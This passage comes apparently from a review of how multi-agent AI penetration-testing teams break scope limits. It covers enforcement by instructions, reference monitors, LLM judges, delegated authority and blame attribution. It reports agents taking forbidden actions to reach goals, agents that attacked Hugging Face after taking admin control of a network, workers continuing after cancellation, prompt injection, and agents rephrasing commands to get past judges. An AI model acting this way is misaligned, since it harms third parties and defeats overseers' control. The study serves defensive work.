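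Critique can also fail after the team has found the culprit. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, hid a disruptive player in teams of four agents playing a cooking game. Teammates publicly blamed the right player in at least 88 per cent of rounds with each type of disruption, but they often didn't describe what had gone wrong, and output did not reliably recover. Stronger instructions to find the culprit cut the output of teams with no disruptive player by 37.5 per cent. The experiment used one small model in a fast game, so it gives little evidence of the size of the effect elsewhere, but it shows that vigilance can reduce a team's output.

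### When a label replaces a check

An orchestrator may also skip a check because it trusts the subagent that did the work. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave orchestrators four subagents, one of which had a risky goal. The researchers labeled each subagent with the model it supposedly ran, its capability, or whether it came from the orchestrator's own model family.

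Orchestrators obtained the risky subagent's answer in 25.9 per cent of tasks when the family labels were true and in 74.6 per cent when the labels were reversed. The share of tasks in which that answer determined what the team did rose less, from 18.1 to 25.3 per cent. In the paired examples that Mao and colleagues print, the set of models changed along with the label, so the label may not explain the whole difference.

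Orchestrators often had the evidence they needed but followed the risky subagent anyway. Averaged over 16 systems, they did so in 72.0 per cent of cases where another subagent contradicted it. Even when they consulted all four subagents, a safer answer was available in 84.0 per cent of the tasks with a dangerous recommendation but decided the outcome in only 25.0 per cent. These orchestrators erred more by giving the wrong subagent too much weight than by leaving the decision to others.

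Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measures in a trial with one orchestrator model. But the harm remaining at the end of the task rose slightly in two of the three software environments, so better delegation did not always produce a safer result.

### Rival explanations

Role prompts that encourage agents to act like ruthless consultants are unlikely to be the main reason teams behave worse than single agents. When Shen and colleagues gave the single agent the same list of roles and asked it to simulate the team's discussion, the team still behaved worse. But a real role also tells an agent which work is its own. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that keeping to an assigned task is often sensible, because an agent that exceeds its assignment can cause harm. Designers of security-testing teams face this problem because they want agents to question a target without otherwise exceeding their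 assignments.

Narrower context clearly matters, as the contradictory news software showed. But it does not seem to fully explain the sepsis results, because giving every coder the safety specification barely changed how often teams tested the software or noticed harm. It fits the news results better, since the specification helped more than a lead did on that task.

Pressure for results alone cannot explain the gap between single agents and teams, because both had the same business goals. With Opus 4.1, the gap on the consulting tasks appeared whether the instructions were neutral or put business first. Pressure can still make a neglected check more dangerous, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying hard to pass a test.

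Agents in a team may also check less because they conform to their peers. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, showed models a wrong answer that simulated peers supposedly agreed on. With two such peers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of programming problems fell from 100 to 23 per cent, and models sometimes worked out the right answer before giving the wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never conformed, yet its teams scored 13.8 points below the single agent on Srinivasan and colleagues' news task, so this kind of conformity probably did not cause that gap.

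### How far the findings apply to security testing

None of these experiments measured scope violations. The closest evidence, Xu and colleagues' work on unauthorised actions, counts against a simple version of diffusion because groups of peers rarely took such actions. Those agents had a clear limit to respect, while the sepsis teams had to choose between two goals. If unclear situations increase diffusion among agents, as they do among human bystanders, diffusion would be a bigger danger with a machine that may be out of scope, such as the orders server, than with one on an exclude list.

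Timing also differs, because coders can repair a faulty classifier before a hospital uses it, but a scope violation happens with the first forbidden command. A safety lead who inspects the finished work would be too late to prevent it. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, when contradicting evidence reached an orchestrator that had consulted all four subagents, the risk spread in 13.4 per cent of tasks if the evidence came before the first action and in 56.5 per cent if it came afterwards.

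Caution also raises the safety scores. A sepsis classifier can catch every case by flagging every patient, much as a security-testing team can stay in scope by doing nothing. An experiment on scope would therefore have to count both the authorised machines a team tested and the forbidden ones it attacked.

Given these results, naming one agent to confirm who runs each server would plausibly work better for the bookshop than telling all four to be careful.

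## Where a scope limit can be enforced

Even if the bookshop's designers assign one agent to confirm who runs each server, that agent can be wrong, and another agent can attack without waiting for its answer. Designers therefore also need an enforcement point, where software can check an action against the scope and block it if it falls outside. They can put a limit in an agent's instructions, in a check that every command must pass, or in the authority that one agent hands to another. Instructions can't block an action, so they aren't strictly an enforcement point, but the bookshop's team had only instructions.

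### Putting the limit in the instructions

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents obey a scope limit when obeying it means failing the task. In each of its 30 simulated web-security tasks, the agent must find a secret string that is out of scope. In one task, an agent with an ordinary helpdesk account has to find out whether the account can read a restricted ticket. The account can read it only if the agent first reassigns the ticket to itself, but the instructions forbid changing a ticket's owner. An agent that tries to read the ticket, fails and stops has done all that the client asked.

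Each of eight models attempted every task nine times: three with no scope limit, three with a casually worded limit, and three with the same limit written as formal rules of engagement. Of the 2,160 runs, 1,440 had a limit. The runs without a limit show how often each model could reach the flag.

Caldwell and colleagues graded the limited runs in two parts. An agent that submitted the correct flag must have broken scope, since no permitted action led to it, and this proved 227 violations. An agent can also cross the boundary without finding the flag, so an AI judge read the other runs for forbidden commands and reported 331 more violations. In 46 of those runs, the agent had obtained the flag but never submitted it. In a recurring pattern, the agent recognised it had gone out of scope and spent its remaining turns looking for a permitted route, but by then it would already have crossed a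 real client's boundary.

| Model | Found the flag with no limit | Proven violations under a limit | Stayed in scope under a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 9.4% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 32.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 67.8% | 23.3% | 42.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 18.9% | 55.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.4% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4% | 20.0% | 60.6% |
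| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12.2% | 4.4% | 75.6% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 4.4% | 86.7% |

Opus 4.8 was better than Sonnet 4.6 at reaching the flag and stayed in scope twice as often, so greater skill doesn't have to mean more violations. The two models with the best scores for staying in scope rarely found the flag even when everything was allowed. They may often have failed to reach the boundary, so their scores are weaker evidence that they respect scope limits.

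The violation rates are upper bounds for two reasons. Every task forces the agent to choose between reaching its goal and respecting the limit, whereas a real test usually offers plenty of permitted work. The judge also flagged some runs that contained no violation. An expert checked 50 flagged runs and 50 cleared ones, confirmed violations in 36 of the flagged runs, and found none in the rest. Correcting for this raises Opus 4.8's score from 70.0 to 77.4 per cent and Sonnet 4.6's from 34.4 to 38.1. The tasks also resemble hacking contests, and an agent that takes a test for a game may be bolder or more careful than usual, which could push the rates up or down.

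None of this puts an upper bound on scope violations by teams, because ScopeBench runs one agent at a time and gives it the limit directly. In a team, a subagent may never receive the limit.

Better drafting doesn't seem to solve the problem either. The formal rules of engagement worked no better than the casual message when averaged over the models, though 30 tasks are too few to rule out a modest difference.

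### Checking every action outside the models

An instruction influences which commands a model writes, while software outside the model can determine which of those commands run. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a limit in a prompt as "a request, not a control" and argues that scope needs a reference monitor, which in operating-system security is a component that every action must pass through.

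The argument is short. Let $S$ be the scope, and let $g(a)=1$ if the check passes a proposed action $a$ and $g(a)=0$ if it blocks it. Suppose that:

- the system issues an action only if $g(a)=1$
- $g(a)=1$ only if $a$ is in $S$.

Then every action that the system issues is in $S$, and no run can violate scope. The proof requires no assumptions about the models. Even if they made careless errors, the limit was lost at a handoff or an attacker controlled them, they could still only propose commands, and a blocked proposal doesn't count as a violation. The result also doesn't depend on how many agents there are or which of them chose the target.

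This is a proof and not a measurement, so everything depends on whether a real system meets the two conditions.

#### Leaving no way round the check

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents an enforcement system called FORGE, whose guarantee holds only if the check covers every channel through which a relevant action can reach the outside world. This is hard to achieve in penetration testing, where agents need general-purpose tools and a single command can start a program that contacts many machines. Noumi and colleagues' procedure rejects any command whose arguments contain a second target. *ActPlane* (2026) puts enforcement in the operating system, on the grounds that many rules concern the order of events or the movement of data, which a check on one tool call can't detect.

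Even an operating-system check on the testers' own machine may not be enough once an attack succeeds. The agents can then send an authorised machine commands that make it contact an unauthorised one, and the check may detect only the authorised address.

The agents must also be unable to alter the check. The risk is realistic, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level control of a system on the company's research network shortly before they attacked Hugging Face. The *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (2026) from OWASP, a software security foundation, requires platforms to validate scope before each action, enforce the list of allowed actions outside the model, and make scope enforcement immutable.

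Such checks slow a system down. In a team of agents that monitors drug safety, FORGE increased running time by about 20 per cent and model costs by about 22 per cent, partly because agents needed extra turns after the check blocked them.

#### Giving the check the right facts

A check that covers every command can still pass the wrong ones. Suppose the bookshop's team had a reference monitor that compared each target's name with the authorised subdomains. The name orders.northgate.example fits, so the monitor would pass the attack, as the orchestrator did. If the monitor instead compared the server's address with a list of machines that the bookshop runs, it would find no match and block the command. This would protect the supplier even if all four agents behaved as before.

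The second version works because, before the attack, somebody found out who runs each machine and stored the answer where the monitor can use it. The reconnaissance agent found the supplier's name but did not record it anywhere a check could look it up.

Commercial products do check names. XBOW sells automated penetration tests, and its *Scope configuration* explains that an operator can add a wildcard rule to cover all the subdomains of a site. Without that rule, XBOW may visit the subdomains it discovers but won't attack them. This default would have protected the orders server, unless the operator had copied a wildcard from the bookshop's rules of engagement. The documentation tells operators to review the proposed scope before they start.

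Amazon Web Services requires customers to prove that they own a domain before its testing agent tests it, according to *Enable an application domain for penetration testing*. This keeps customers from attacking a stranger's website. The bookshop would pass this check because it owns northgate.example, but proof that it controls the domain doesn't establish who runs each server behind it.

A monitor that blocks everything not on a list of known machines will block some newly discovered machines that the client would gladly have had tested. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes a third verdict for such cases. A model estimates the probability that a newly discovered system is in scope, and a doubtful system, such as one with an estimate of 0.55, goes to a person. The design also guarantees the same verdict whenever the system and the scope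 are the same. Consistency is useful, but a model that had only the name of the orders server could be consistently wrong about it.

Noumi and colleagues' check has a narrower gap. It compares only an action's target with the scope, so it would pass a command to crash an authorised machine even if the rules forbade disruption.

### Using a model as the check

Some limits can't be written as a list of addresses. A person can understand "Avoid changing ticket ownership", but a programmer would have to anticipate every command that might change ownership. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), a companion to ScopeBench, tested whether a second model could apply such limits by reading each proposed command and accepting or rejecting it before it ran.

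Five professional penetration testers labelled all 4,897 commands in 100 recorded runs on ScopeBench tasks. By majority vote, they classed 7.7 per cent as violations. Eight models then judged the same commands with five levels of context. The first level was a general policy that was the same for every task. The second added the user's request, which contained the scope. The third added the agent's earlier commands, the fourth added summaries of the results, and the fifth provided the whole record, including the agent's reasoning.

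| Judge and what it read | Violations caught | Rejections that were correct | Commands rejected | Cost per 1,000 commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, general policy only | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | $0.79 |
| GLM-5.2, request and earlier commands | 87.2% | 50.1% | 13.3% | $3.22 |
| GLM-5.2, whole record | 86.2% | 52.9% | 12.6% | $6.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, request only | 94.2% | 38.6% | 18.8% | $4.20 |
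| Claude Opus 4.8, whole record | 84.1% | 46.1% | 13.9% | $17.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, request only | 80.8% | 42.0% | 14.7% | $2.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, request and earlier commands | 42.8% | 58.3% | 5.6% | $4.37 |

When given only the general policy, seven of the eight judges caught almost nothing. If a judge monitoring a subagent reads the orchestrator's message instead of the client's rules, and that message leaves out the scope limit, the judge has no more information about the limit than those seven had. It needs the rules of engagement from a source that the agents don't rewrite.

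More context didn't reliably help. Sonnet 4.6 caught about half as many violations when it could also read the agent's earlier commands. Caldwell and colleagues recommend GLM-5.2 with the request and earlier commands for teams limiting costs, and Opus 4.8 with the request alone where missing a violation would be unacceptable.

The Opus judge costs about 21 cents per run, at an average of 49 commands. Its errors are a bigger obstacle than its price. The violating runs contained roughly five forbidden commands each. If the judge missed each one independently with a probability of 5.8 per cent, at least one would get through in about a quarter of those runs. The same calculation for the GLM judge gives about half. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, and an agent might change course after a rejection or keep rephrasing the command until the judge accepted it. Even so, a judge that catches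 94 per cent of violations falls well short of the reference monitor's guarantee.

ScopeBench's tasks tempt agents to overstep, so false alarms would also make up a larger share of rejections in ordinary work. If only 1 per cent of commands were violations and the Opus judge had the same error rates, about one rejection in 14 would be correct.

The penetration testers themselves disagreed about 11.9 per cent of the commands. The experts averaged 0.78 when each was compared with the majority of the others, and the best judge scored 0.66, on a scale that combines the share of violations caught with the share of rejections that were correct. So part of the problem is the scope itself. The reference-monitor argument assumes that every action is either in $S$ or outside it, but a limit written in ordinary language may not determine which.

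Caldwell and colleagues didn't test whether text from an agent or a hostile website could cause a judge to accept a forbidden command. The risk grows as the judge reads more of the record, because some of that text comes from the targets.

### Narrowing the authority that agents hand on

A designer can also limit what each agent is able to do before it proposes anything. In Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, authority passes along a chain from a person, $p_0$, to an orchestrator, $p_1$, and on to its subagents. Each agent's authority is the overlap between its delegator's authority and its own role:

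$$S(p_i)=S(p_{i-1})\sqcap S_{\text{role}}(p_i).$$

Here $S$ has four parts: the permitted systems, the permitted kinds of action, the permitted classes of data and the prohibited combinations of actions. The operation $\sqcap$ takes the intersection ($\cap$) of each of the first three parts, so an agent keeps only what both sides permit. It takes the union of the prohibited combinations, so a prohibition from either side stays in force.

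Software outside the models computes the overlap, so an orchestrator that forgets to mention a prohibition doesn't thereby lift it.

Suppose the bookshop has three subdomains, www, staff and orders, and the rules allow scanning and testing for weaknesses but not crashing machines. The exploit agent's tools can test for weaknesses and crash machines, so its permitted actions are {scan, test} ∩ {test, crash}, which leaves only testing. The systems it may act on depend on how somebody wrote the original grant.

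| Holder of the authority | If the grant follows the names | If the grant follows who runs the servers |
|---|---|---|
| The person who starts the test | www, staff, orders | www, staff |
| The orchestrator, whose role covers all three | www, staff, orders | www, staff |
| The exploit agent, assigned to orders | orders | nothing |

With the grant in the right-hand column, the orchestrator can still assign the orders server to the exploit agent, but the overlap is empty and the attack can't go ahead. With the grant based on names, the attack proceeds even though the rule works perfectly, because narrowing preserves a limit from one agent to the next but can't add one that was missing at the start.

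The rule also guards against the confused deputy problem, because any access the exploit agent held under another contract would not count towards the bookshop's test.

The drawback is that no agent can add to the scope a machine discovered during the test. Someone with the authority to widen the original grant has to add it.

#### What the tests of narrowing found

Muruaga proves that the set of systems an agent can reach never grows from one delegation to the next, provided the software also keeps a running total of the risk that earlier agents have used up. The set stays the same if every role is as broad as the one before. In 99 simulated chains with two to eight handoffs, the software made the expected decision every time. Muruaga wrote those scenarios, so the results mainly confirm that the program follows the rule.

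Other experiments tested the whole system, including a list of prohibited combinations and a check against the declared purpose of the task. Muruaga inserted the harmful command directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so that the results would not depend on whether a model fell for an attack. Of 609 such attacks on simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, 18 succeeded. This low rate is mostly due to the checks on combinations and purpose, so it is weak evidence that narrowing works on its own.

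Under the strictest settings, the protection lowered agents' completion rate on legitimate tasks by 13.9 percentage points. The drop was 8.6 points when a simulated person approved actions that the software would otherwise have blocked for lack of approval.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to confidential data. An agent can pass on only a subset of its own permissions, and withdrawing one agent's authority also withdraws it from every agent further down the chain. In a security test, this withdrawal would matter whenever the client calls a halt while subagents are still working. In five cases where a worker tried to continue after its task had been cancelled, DelegateGuard stopped it every time, while a fixed list of permitted destinations always let it through.

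Tran-Truong and colleagues also planted malicious instructions in material that the agents read. One small open model proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 cases, and another did so in 44. DelegateGuard blocked all of these actions because the original grant was correct. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside destination to the grant, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, though the enforcement software had not changed. A name-based grant for the bookshop contains the same kind of error.

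#### What narrowing cannot prevent

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove a limit on any monitor that checks who is acting, the purpose, the operation, the class of data and the destination, but not the content of the message. If such a monitor permits messages to a destination that outsiders can read, it will permit some message that carries a secret there.

Because the monitor ignores content, it must make the same decision about two messages that differ only in content. If it permits a harmless message, it must also permit an otherwise identical message that contains the secret.

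In the longest experiment, agents exchanged messages and could revise a plan after a refusal. DelegateGuard reduced the number of workflows that leaked from 38 to 9 out of 45. All nine leaks occurred in a code-review task where agents were supposed to post comments on a public page. In a separate set of attacks, a filter that inspected content stopped every leak but also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks.

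The same reasoning applies beyond secrets. Whenever two actions look identical to a check and only one is authorised, the check will get one of them wrong. A monitor that reads only names can't distinguish a subdomain run by the bookshop from one run by the supplier, and a monitor that reads only targets can't distinguish a gentle test from one that crashes the machine. Designers can fix a particular failure by giving the check the missing fact, but only if they know what it is.

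### Violations that get past all three

In the helpdesk task, a forbidden change can get past every layer. The agent uses its own account on an authorised system, through a tool it needs for the rest of the test. Its instructions forbid reassigning tickets, but agents often disobey instructions. A check on the target allows the command because the system is authorised. Narrowing the grant helps only if it distinguishes reading a ticket from reassigning one, and a grant that permits web requests to the helpdesk does not. A judge that reads the client's request is the most likely to catch the change, but it will sometimes miss it.

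Muruaga's results suggest that this gap is large. On a benchmark of harmful commands, the system blocked every attempt to steal data by prohibiting the combination of steps that theft requires. But 60.4 per cent of the attacks that did their damage with a single action still succeeded. Muruaga attributes these to actions that the agent was authorised to take and that were harmful only because of details such as the value it entered or the record it chose. Adding finer kinds of action would catch more of them, but somebody would have to write and maintain more rules.

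Harm can also come from a sequence of actions that are each permitted. An agent might be allowed to read customer records and to send email, though the client would never want it to do one and then the other. Muruaga's list of forbidden combinations deals with this when it is complete, but removing a single pair raised the share of attempted data thefts that succeeded from zero to 39.9 per cent.

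No layer helps if the rules of engagement are wrong. If the bookshop had mistakenly listed the supplier's orders server among its own machines, the agents would have followed their instructions, the monitor would have found the address on its list, and the exploit agent would have had the authority to attack, even though the supplier had not consented.

### What a human approver adds

A human approver can settle questions that the software can't, for example by calling the client to check whether a machine belongs to them. Approval is therefore most useful for a system that no list covers. It is much less useful when the approver has only the agents' own summary to go on.

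If the bookshop's orchestrator had asked a person to approve an attack on "orders.northgate.example, highest-ranked target, matches authorised subdomains", the person would probably have agreed. The request is accurate, but it omits which company runs the server, the one fact that should have stopped the attack, so the approval would not have worked as a check. If the request had named that company, the same person would have had good reason to refuse.

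*Towards Selection as Power* (2026) similarly argues that automated rules usually come at the end of a decision and take the list of options as given, so an agent that draws up the list can influence the outcome while complying with every rule. It can influence an approver who picks from a shortlist in the same way. An agent can have this influence without trying to deceive anyone, as the bookshop's selection agent did.

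Approval also has to apply to the action that runs. In Muruaga's system, each approval works once, for one exact command and its details, so an agent can't get consent for a mild test and then run a harsher one. This doesn't ensure that the approver understands the command.

If the Opus judge in ScopeJudge sent every rejected command to a person, they would get about nine approval requests per run, five or six of them false alarms. Caldwell and colleagues warn that people who receive many such requests soon accept them without understanding them. A single approval, such as the one for switching to exploitation in Somma and colleagues' system, avoids that problem but covers targets the agents haven't yet picked.

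A workable compromise would be for software to decide the clear cases and for people to review only machines whose ownership is uncertain. Each approval request would give the server's address, the company that runs it, the source of that information and the rule that is supposed to authorise the attack. Nobody appears to have tested whether approvers catch more scope violations with such requests.

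### Who answers for each enforcement point

As a starting point, whoever could have changed a safeguard should have to explain how it was set up. This excludes models, because people choose the instructions, checks and permissions.

| Safeguard | Who answers for it | What they should be able to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The leader of the test | Which agents received the limits, and in what words |
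| The check on each action | The organisation that runs the platform | How it ensured that no command could avoid or alter the check |
| The facts the check uses | The client and the leader of the test | How they established who runs each system |
| The original grant of authority | The person who issued it | Why it covered each system and kind of action |
| Human approval | The approver and the designer of the request | What the approver was shown, and what the approver did to confirm it |

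Dividing the duties this way separates faults that would otherwise look alike. Tran-Truong and colleagues treat the component that turns a user's task into a grant as one the operator has to trust, and they recommend a signed log of every grant. If the software then enforces an overly broad grant, investigators can use the log to find the person or rule that issued it, without having to work out why a model attacked the system.

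The division can also leave ownership unchecked, because the platform's operator may assume that the client has confirmed the list of machines while the client assumes that the platform checks ownership. People would then be making the same mistake as the bookshop agents. The rules of engagement could prevent this by naming who confirms the ownership of each system, just as they already name the testers.

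OWASP's standard requires a written matrix of who holds which authority and, for platforms seeking its middle tier, a record of how authority passed along the chain. It applies to vendors, firms that run tests as a service and companies that test their own systems. But according to OWASP's *APTS*, the project's overview page, the standard has 173 requirements but no certification body or compulsory outside audit, and an organisation may assess its own compliance. A client who wants to know whether a platform checks every command will have to ask for the evidence or pay somebody to test the check.

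## Tracing a violation and measuring each component's share

People can answer for a safeguard only if records show how it worked during the test. If the supplier complained to the bookshop about the attack on its orders server, an investigator would have to trace the exploit agent's first command back to the omissions that led to it, and then judge how much each component contributed.

### What the records need to show

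For each handoff, an investigator needs to know who delegated what to whom, with what authority, based on what information, and what checks anyone made. Some logs hold only what the agents wrote. In the bookshop example, such a log would show the orchestrator passing on an address and the exploit agent attacking it. It would not show that the exploit agent had never seen the rules of engagement, so the investigator could not tell whether the agent had ignored a limit or never received it.

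In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 184 failures from an earlier collection, Who&When, which recorded only the agents' outputs. They judged that a developer could not reliably work out the cause of at least 21 per cent of these failures. Their own collection, TraceElephant, also records the full input to each step, the logs from software tools, each agent's standing instructions and the design of the system.

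| What an investigator needs | In the bookshop example | Where TraceElephant's format would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Who delegated what to whom | The orchestrator gave the exploit agent an address to attack | The numbered steps, with the agents' names |
| With what authority | The client authorised the shop's own systems and excluded those that third parties run | No field, though the text of an instruction may mention it |
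| On what information | The exploit agent had only the address | The full input to each step |
| Which check anyone applied | The orchestrator compared the name with the authorised subdomains | No field |

TraceElephant is for developers trying to find out why a system failed at its task, which may explain why it has no fields for authority and checks. Someone investigating a scope violation needs both. A missing check is especially hard to find afterwards because it produces no output. One remedy would be to require a log entry for every command, naming the check that cleared it and the facts the check used, or "none" if there was no check. The bookshop's log would then show that the team had matched the server's name but had not looked up who ran it.

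### Finding the decisive step

Failure attribution means identifying from the records which agent and which step led to a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed automating it and defined what an automated method should look for. Let $Z(\tau)=1$ if a run $\tau$ fails and $0$ if it succeeds. Take a mistake that agent $i$ made at step $t$, replace it with a correct action, keep everything before it the same and let the later steps adjust. Call the new run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is a decisive error if

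$$Z(\tau)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0.$$

If several mistakes pass this test, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest.

Chen and colleagues instead look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, taking into account checks that should have caught an error. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a verifier meant to catch such inventions misses it. The decisive step is the verifier's, because the team could have recovered until then.

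These definitions can point to different agents in the bookshop case. Zhang and colleagues' test points to the reconnaissance agent, which left out the supplier's name before any other agent erred. But that agent's task was only to list subdomains, so it is debatable whether the omission was a mistake. The rule about missed checks points to the orchestrator if confirming who ran each server was its job, but nobody had explicitly assigned it that job. If it wasn't, the investigator has to ask when the attack became inevitable. Strictly, that was when the exploit agent sent its command. That agent had the final say but the least information about the server.

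The rule about missed checks is the most useful of these for accountability because it ties the decisive step to a duty that somebody assigned. It works only if the records include those duties. If an automated tool names a single responsible agent without a record of duties, its answer may depend more on how its makers defined responsibility than on what happened in the run.

### How accurate automated attribution is

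Attributing failures by hand is slow. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the 184 failures in Who&When, which came from 127 agent systems, and each was unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels. Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the agent and step that the experts had agreed on. Reading the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent, while reading it step by step worked best for finding the step.

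| Collection | What the model could use | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Mainly the agents' outputs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant | The agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant | The full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant | The full record, and the ability to re-run the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The Who&When figures average trials in which the model had the correct answer to the agents' task and trials in which it did not, while the TraceElephant figures come only from trials in which it had the answer. The rows for TraceElephant, which has 220 failures, therefore make the fairer comparison. They show that recording what each agent received and how the system was set up helps much more than being able to re-run the system.

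In Who&When, models' accuracy at identifying the exact step fell almost to zero on long logs of 93 to 130 steps. They could still narrow the search. On logs from one carefully built system, the model that read the whole log at once came within five steps of the correct one 43 per cent of the time.

Early errors were also hard to find in one of the systems that Chen and colleagues tested. Models identified the decisive step 8 per cent of the time when it fell in the first third of the run and 52 per cent of the time when it fell in the last third. An early error may have no visible effect until much later, as happened when the reconnaissance agent left out the supplier's name.

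Newer models would probably do better, since these results come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But even experts do not fully agree on the right answers. Before the TraceElephant annotators discussed their labels, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The tasks were general research and programming, and none of the failures that the models had to explain were scope violations.

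Studies disagree about which kind of agent is usually at fault. In TraceElephant, orchestrators and planners accounted for 18 to 29 per cent of failures, depending on the system. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributed a substantial majority of failures to the orchestrator and 32.4 per cent to the agents that carried out its tasks. The studies used different systems and may have used different rules for assigning fault. An investigator should not presume that the orchestrator is responsible just because it usually is in one benchmark.

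### Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility

Choosing one decisive step gives a poor picture of a failure that several components could have prevented. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, instead give every cause of an outcome a score, which they call its degree of responsibility:

$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

Here $k$ is the fewest other changes needed before changing this component's choice would change the outcome. Anything that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each vote for the winner scores 1, because switching that vote alone would change the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before switching any one vote could change the result, so each vote scores 1/6.

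| Case | Other changes needed ($k$) | Score for each component |
|---|---|---|
| Four agents each omit a check, and any one check would have prevented the attack | 0 | 1 |
| Three agents vote for a target, and two votes are enough | 1 | 1/2 |
| 700 agents attack, and any one of them would have been enough | 699 | 1/700 |

The bookshop case fits the top row if a check by any one of its agents would have led the team to leave the server alone. The scores add up to 4, so they are not shares of a fixed total. An agent's score is not reduced because three others also failed to check.

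The scores depend on the assumptions. Suppose the selection agent would have dropped the supplier's name from its ranking even if the reconnaissance agent had reported it. Reporting the name would then have prevented the attack only if the selection agent had also behaved differently, so the reconnaissance agent's omission would score 1/2.

Chockler and Halpern show the same sensitivity to the choice of model with an example of two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. In a model that ignores which rock arrived first, each throw scores 1/2. In a model that includes the order, Billy's throw scores 0 and Suzy's scores 1/2 or 1, depending on which hypothetical situations the model allows. If two agents attack the same server, an investigator may therefore need to know which command arrived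 first.

The score also depends on which outcome the investigator is trying to explain. The bottom row of the table simplifies the Hugging Face attack, because many of the roughly 700 agents relied on a weakness that one agent had found. Even if any of them could have broken in alone, the score of 1/700 would apply only to the fact that somebody attacked the company. Each agent that sent a forbidden command would still score 1 for that command, which was itself a scope violation. OpenAI's decision to resume the tests, which made the attack possible, would also score 1.

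Designers can use the measure before anything goes wrong. If three independent checks are working, each able to keep the team away from a forbidden server on its own, each scores 1/3 for the server's safety, and the server stays safe even if two fail. A check that scores 1 has no backup. The bookshop would have wanted low scores like these, but having several agents didn't help because none of them made the check.

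### Why a causal share is not blame

The supplier's decision to run an orders server also scores 1 for the attack, since there would have been nothing to attack without it, but nobody would blame the supplier for that. In the vote on separate conditions described earlier, agents B and C each score 1 for the votes that let the attack through, even though both concluded that the team should leave the machine alone.

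A low score is not an excuse either, because a designer can lower every agent's score by adding more agents that can each carry out an attack alone, while the danger stays the same or grows. Chockler and Halpern note that under American injury law, one wrongdoer's responsibility often does not shrink when another also caused the harm. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the score, and say that moral judgements also need to consider intentions and the available alternatives.

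People's intuitions seem to follow the measure to some extent. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain events, describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado that used a triangle-counting game played in groups. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility to group members better than a test of whether the result would have changed without each person. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) also reviews a refined definition of cause that considers what is normal, which might help to separate a missing check from the supplier's ordinary decision to run a server.

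Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame takes into account what the agent believed before it acted. It is the average of the agent's responsibility scores across the situations it thought possible, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. In their example, only one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a responsibility score of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others score 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

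The bookshop's exploit agent might reasonably have believed that only one in 100 of the addresses it received was out of scope. Its responsibility for the attack is 1, but its degree of blame is 0.01. The orchestrator had more reason for doubt because it had read a rule excluding third-party systems. If it should have put the chance that an address was out of scope at one in five, its degree of blame is 0.2. These probabilities are invented, and most of the effort in a real case goes into choosing them. In a similar example from Chockler and Halpern, a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing its side effects. The doctor's degree of blame is zero given what the doctor believed, but high given what a competent doctor should have found out.

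Naumov (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, holds that an agent or group is to blame for an outcome only if it knew how to prevent it. Naumov and Tao set the same condition for responsibility. None of the bookshop's agents meets this condition alone. Whether the team meets it depends on whether a group can know something when one member has the supplier's name and another has the rule against attacking suppliers.

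### When the group could have coordinated

Blame based on individual beliefs can disappear when many agents act together. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so they all do. Their predictions are correct, and none of them could have saved the fish alone, so each fisherman's blame is close to zero. Yet the group is clearly to blame if its members could easily have agreed on a limit.

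Friedenberg and Halpern therefore measure how much coordination could have reduced the chance of the bad outcome, and at what cost. For any alternative that the group could have arranged, its score is

$$\delta\,\frac{N-\max(c_2-c_1,0)}{N},$$

where $\delta$ is the reduction in the probability of the outcome, $c_1$ is the cost of what the group did, $c_2$ is the cost of the alternative, and $N$ determines how heavily cost counts. The group's degree of blame is the highest score for any alternative.

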